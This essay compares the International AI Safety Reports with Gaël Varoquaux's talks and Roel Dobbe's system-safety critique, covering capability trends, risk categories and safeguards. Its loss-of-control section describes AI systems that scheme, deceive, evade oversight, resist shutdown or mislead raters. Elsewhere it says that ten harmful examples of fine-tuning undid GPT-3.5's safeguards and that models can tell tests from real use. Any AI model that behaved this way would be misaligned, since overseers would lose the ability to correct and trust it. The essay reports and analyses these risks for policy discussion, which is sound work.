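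The evaluation organisation METR tracks progress on long tasks using the 50% time horizon, introduced by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025). This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes METR's chart of these horizons as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. The 2026 report's figure is far shorter, at half an hour, partly because it is for tasks that models complete reliably, a much harder standard than succeeding half the time.

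In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete new, harder tasks with checkable answers, involving up to 27 hours of work, at a 50% success rate. That is more than three eight-hour days, so the 2025 report's statement that AI could not carry out multi-day programming projects is out of date, at least for tasks of this kind and at that success rate. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 also makes it hard to defend the interim report's view that AI could not develop entirely novel complex ideas.

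METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. An earlier LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had calculated the same rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of companies' compute and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November figure does not show this slowdown yet.

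In software and mathematics, the record since January 2025 supports the experts who expected rapid progress over those who expected an early slowdown. It is less clear how far this extends to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. The 2025 International AI Safety Report made the same distinction when discussing AI-generated training data.

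It is less clear why models improved, because reasoning models combine a new training method with heavy use of compute. Better scores also cannot confirm the projection of 100 times more training compute by the end of 2026, because the improvement could have other causes.

In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and the company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and more organisational investment. That explanation directly supports the value of scale, and it comes from a company that can see its own training data and budgets. However, outsiders cannot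 tell how much of the gain came from compute alone.

The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis a few weeks later. He told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). He was discussing four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November, not only Argon, so the two accounts may both be right. If AI is now finding better training methods, companies may be using compute to improve algorithmic efficiency, and the 56% and 44% in the calculation above would no longer represent separate causes.

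## What the reports concluded about risks, and which risks Varoquaux stresses

The interim report and the 2025 report sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes. Malicious use means that people use AI to do harm. Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended, such as false medical advice. Systemic risks come from wide use of AI across society and include job losses and pollution. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* includes some malicious uses for completeness and says they may not currently be serious risks at all.

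In the 2025 report, Bengio and his team treated several harms as well established: scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. Evidence was still emerging on large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years.

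### Malicious use and everyday malfunctions

Reports of harm from fake content were common by January 2025, but nobody had reliable statistics on how often it happened. Little evidence showed how widespread or effective AI-assisted political manipulation was. In cybersecurity, researchers had built systems that could find and exploit some weaknesses on their own. With human help, one such system discovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. It was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

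The evidence on biological weapons had changed quickly. In an early study of 2023 chatbots, people with only an internet connection obtained weapons-related information about as often as people who also had AI. In later experiments described by Bengio, an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access, and one company raised its rating of the risk from "low" to "medium". But turning a plan into a weapon still takes substantial resources and expertise, and much of the relevant research is classified.

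Among malfunctions, the writers knew of cases in which unreliable answers had caused harm, but not how common they were. They had stronger evidence of bias. Several studies found that language models respond differently to African American Vernacular English and Standard American English. In his 2024 review, Varoquaux describes a related study, done with Chen and colleagues, of how far users can trust a language model's confidence in its own answers. When the model gave facts about well-known people, its confidence was reasonably accurate for Americans but far too high for people from South-East Asia. A user who relied on that confidence to filter out errors would miss more errors about people of some nationalities than others.

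### Loss of control

Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In January 2025, experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause this, but they disagreed about how likely it was over the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

Loss of control could happen passively, if people handed decisions to systems too fast or opaque to check, or trusted systems so much that they stopped checking. Researchers have studied this possibility very little. Most discussion is about active loss of control, in which a system hides what it is doing or resists being shut down. For that to happen, a system would have to be able to undermine human control and actually do so.

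Bengio lists ten relevant abilities, including deception, long-term planning, self-copying and cyberattack. Nobody knows which combination would be enough, partly because that depends on the safeguards and on what the system can access. Before OpenAI released its o1 model, outside testers reported that it had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading oversight.

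A system might use such abilities because somebody told it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against the intentions of its developers and users. One cause of misalignment is poor feedback in training. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to summarise texts using ratings from people who were short of time. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often contained invented quotations that the raters believed.

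A system can also learn the wrong behavior from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that always appeared in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location. There was little evidence that this kind of error was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

The theoretical argument for worrying about more capable systems starts from the fact that an overseer can interfere with almost any goal. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it does not value its own survival. Some mathematical models suggest that most of the goals a highly capable system might acquire in training would give it similar reasons to evade control.

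Some of the main models, however, rest on the false assumption that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in every possible way. They also rely on the idea that a system has "goals", which researchers do not understand well and cannot observe directly in today's AI systems. The argument gives a reason to take the danger seriously but no way to estimate its probability.

The consequences are uncertain too. Some researchers expect that a severe loss of control could lead to human extinction, but they have described only in broad outline how this would happen. The damage might also be limited, as with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. In the interim report, Bengio attributes many of the experts' disagreements about severe risks to different expectations about what steps society will take and how well they will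 work.

### Market concentration, the environment and privacy

The 2025 report covers six systemic risks, and the evidence for them varies. One study estimated that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies, though this includes jobs in which it could make workers more productive. Another found that writers on one online platform were earning 5.2% less a month four months after ChatGPT's release. The global divide in AI research exists largely because poorer countries lack computing power. On copyright, website owners were increasingly blocking the programs that collect training data.

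Market concentration is easy to document. Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled 67% of cloud computing, and the computation to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $191 million. Large companies can spread such costs over many customers and use the data those customers generate to improve their models. Bengio warns that a few companies will probably dominate decisions about AI, and that some companies or governments could use AI for manipulation, censorship and control. A fault in one widely used model could also disrupt hospitals, banks and other services at the same time. There is no established method for predicting how such a failure would spread, so this danger is much harder to measure.

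AI's share of the world's emissions was still small. Data centres and data networks caused about 1% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and AI used 10% to 28% of data centres' energy. Multiplying these figures gives AI 0.1% to 0.28% of energy-related emissions. This estimate is rough because the 1% includes data networks, but AI's share was measured only for data centres.

The growth in AI's energy use is more worrying than its current level. The energy needed for each unit of computation was falling by 26% a year, but training compute was growing fourfold, so the energy used in training would still roughly triple each year (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3). Everyday use takes more energy than training. In 2022, Google and Meta attributed 60% to 70% of their AI energy use to it. Google's total emissions rose 48% between 2019 and 2023, which the company linked to data centres and the use of AI in its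 products. As Varoquaux and his co-authors also warn, increased use may cancel out the gains from greater efficiency (the Jevons paradox).

AI can threaten privacy by revealing personal information from its training data, leaking what users tell it, or helping someone investigate a particular person. Removing names and other identifying details is not enough, because models can often still infer facts such as a person's drug use. Bengio and his team list privacy violations among the well-established harms. Yet they also write that researchers had found no evidence of widespread violations (in the executive summary) or of "explicit" ones (in the chapter on privacy). These statements are compatible only if the list refers to leaks demonstrated in experiments and the other two statements refer to violations in ordinary use. Violations can stay hidden for a long time, so the lack of evidence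 is only mildly reassuring.

### The limits of existing safeguards

The available protections against all these risks were weak. The International AI Safety Report concludes that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". Developers train models on examples of attacks to make the models resist them, but attackers find new ones with low to moderate effort. Safety training tends to suppress dangerous abilities without removing them. In one study, further training on just ten harmful examples undid GPT-3.5's safeguards.

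Tests before release do not solve the problem, because they cover only a sample of situations and companies sometimes gave outside testers just a few days. Developers also understand little about how their models work internally, and computer scientists cannot guarantee that a system will never do a particular thing. The International AI Safety Report recommends several independent layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. It says this approach suits accidents and misuse but is generally not enough for systemic risks.

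### What the 2026 report changed

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They no longer give separate sections to bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration or the global research divide, which leaves labour markets and a new subject, human autonomy, under systemic risks. They explain that careful analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel, are assessing the broader concerns. They did not find that the other problems had become less serious.

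Evidence for several remaining risks had grown. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Companies' security analyses indicated that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Models had also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that AI systems may show early signs of behaviour relevant to loss of control but are not yet highly capable of it. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

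### The list in Varoquaux's talks

Varoquaux showed the same list of risks in Shanghai in July 2024 and in a talk called *AI: from tech to public policy* in January 2025. The list divides risks into three classes, as the reports do, although the second report to use those classes didn't come out until January 2025.

| Class | 2025 report | Varoquaux's slides |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions, or "imperfections" in the slides | Unreliable answers, bias, loss of control | Discrimination and stereotyping, misinformation, threats to privacy, harmful content, intellectual property violations |
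| Malicious use | Harmful fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Cybercrime, cyberterrorism, biosecurity, mass surveillance |
| Systemic risks | Labour market, global research divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Concentration of power, labour market, weaker cultural diversity, electricity and carbon footprint, "critical emergent behavior" |

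The list is not a statement of his personal priorities. Varoquaux introduced the Shanghai talk as a summary of the work of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, on which he had served. He described the January talk as a mix of personal views and the main messages of "collaborative reports", including the safety report, and labelled a later part of it as personal thoughts.

Most of the differences in the table are about classification. Privacy, for example, is classed as an imperfection in the slides and as a systemic risk in the 2025 report. The main difference is loss of control, which has a chapter in the 2025 report but is not named in the slides. The closest item is "critical emergent behavior", which Varoquaux does not define. The 2025 report's glossary uses "emergent behaviour" for any action that developers and users did not program or intend, which would include loss of control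 but also much milder surprises. Misinformation, privacy, bias, energy use and concentrated power each have at least one slide of their own in both talks, but emergent behaviour does not.

The talks and his review of 2024 do not show how likely Varoquaux thinks loss of control is, or whether he believes AI could cause human extinction. Some of his wording sounds sceptical. He calls some of the dangers people see in new technology "fantasized", and the January section on risks is subtitled "Beyond fantasms". But he does not say which fears he has in mind.

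### Power, privacy and open source

Varoquaux is clearer about power in his own writing. In his review of 2024, he argues that training costs, scarce skills, large stores of user data and above all hardware concentrate AI in a few hands. He writes that only one company makes the chips everyone needs, and that most of the world has to rent computing power from "big landlords". This simplifies the hardware market a little, since several large technology companies are developing their own AI chips, according to the 2025 report.

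He connects privacy to the same concern. People give up private information through social networks, search engines and chatbots, and he warns that powerful groups have historically used such information to gain more power. European law tries to limit this loss of privacy, but he thinks it is hard to regulate services that Europe does not control. The harm he describes does not require a leak, since a company that keeps personal data secure can still use it to influence people. The 2025 report focuses more on leaks and malicious outsiders.

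Varoquaux goes further in the slides marked as personal, where he describes technology that sells influence to the highest bidder and allows the rich to control the minds of the poor. He also argues that respecting privacy and the environment puts a company at a disadvantage, and that regulation could correct this but fails because countries compete. Bengio similarly argues that companies have an incentive to cut corners on safety to get ahead when development is expensive and each extra customer costs little. The 2025 report supports this with economic theory and examples from other industries, because direct studies of safety spending in AI were lacking.

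In both talks, Varoquaux proposes "collective appropriation" as the remedy. He wants people throughout society to have a say in AI and be able to use it for their own benefit. The French word *appropriation* often means learning to use something and making it one's own, and he does not appear to be calling for public ownership of AI companies. Collective appropriation requires open-source software and "commons", resources that many people share and maintain. In the slides, he says that openness encourages innovation and reduces bias. He also warns that legal liability could kill open-source projects, and he criticises "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting its commercial use or withholding parts of it.

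The slides' list of challenges to open source does not include misuse, which is central to the 2025 report's chapter on open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models. Bengio acknowledges that they help researchers find flaws and let smaller groups adapt AI to their needs. But users can remove the safeguards more easily, and a developer cannot recall the copies. Several studies found that releasing open image generators had led to a significant increase in sexual abuse material.

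Whether openness reduces concentration is also uncertain. Open models help small companies build applications, but the large companies that release them can set industry standards and use outsiders' improvements for free. In a personal slide, Varoquaux concedes that open source "no longer enables setting the agenda" because large-scale AI has become so expensive. He may therefore think open source is necessary but not sufficient.

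He ends the January talk by describing a "battle" of narratives between techno-optimists and "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster. He joins neither camp. He repeats that AI is neither good nor bad in itself, and that its effects depend on what society does with it. Bengio and his team likewise write that people's choices will determine AI's future, but Varoquaux puts more emphasis on who has the power to make them.

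### The system-safety critique

A week after the 2025 report came out, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology published *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that studies how equipment, people, organisations and rules together cause or prevent accidents. Dobbe argues that the report wrongly treats safety as a property of the AI model itself.

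Varoquaux's main point is that reliability and safety are different. A facial-recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aviation can remain safe because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden changes. He also objects to calling malfunctions "unintended" harms. Once developers know that a model invents facts, they can foresee the damage, and he thinks they, not users, should be responsible for preventing it. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that simpler models will often be better where lives are at stake.

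Dobbe cites the paper by Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker to support his claim that belief in scaling is flawed and adds to safety hazards. The paper does not test whether larger models cause more accidents, so the claim about safety hazards depends on Dobbe's argument that complex, opaque software is hard to make safe.

"Too technical" is an unfair description of the whole report. Bengio and his team devote six sections to systemic risks, and another to competition, legal liability and companies that grow too important to fail. They also recommend a system-safety approach that takes account of organisations and human behaviour, as Dobbe acknowledges. His criticism is much stronger on solutions. The chapter on managing risks is titled "Technical approaches to risk management", and the executive summary does not mention system safety. The writers also admit that layers of protection are generally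 not enough for systemic risks, which supports his criticism. The report focuses on technical solutions partly because its remit does not allow it to recommend policies.

Varoquaux has not commented publicly on the critique, but one of his personal slides makes a similar point: "Tech, by itself, is not enough".

Bengio and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply either. Their 2026 edition is closer to Dobbe's views in some ways. They call the chapter simply "Risk management" and add a section on making society more resilient. They thank Dobbe as an informal reviewer, and one of their core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had earlier written a paper with him on finding hazards in AI systems. This suggests the team took his ideas seriously, though they may have made the changes for other reasons. But they also dropped the environment as a separate subject, although Dobbe had wanted AI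 safety discussions to take more account of it.
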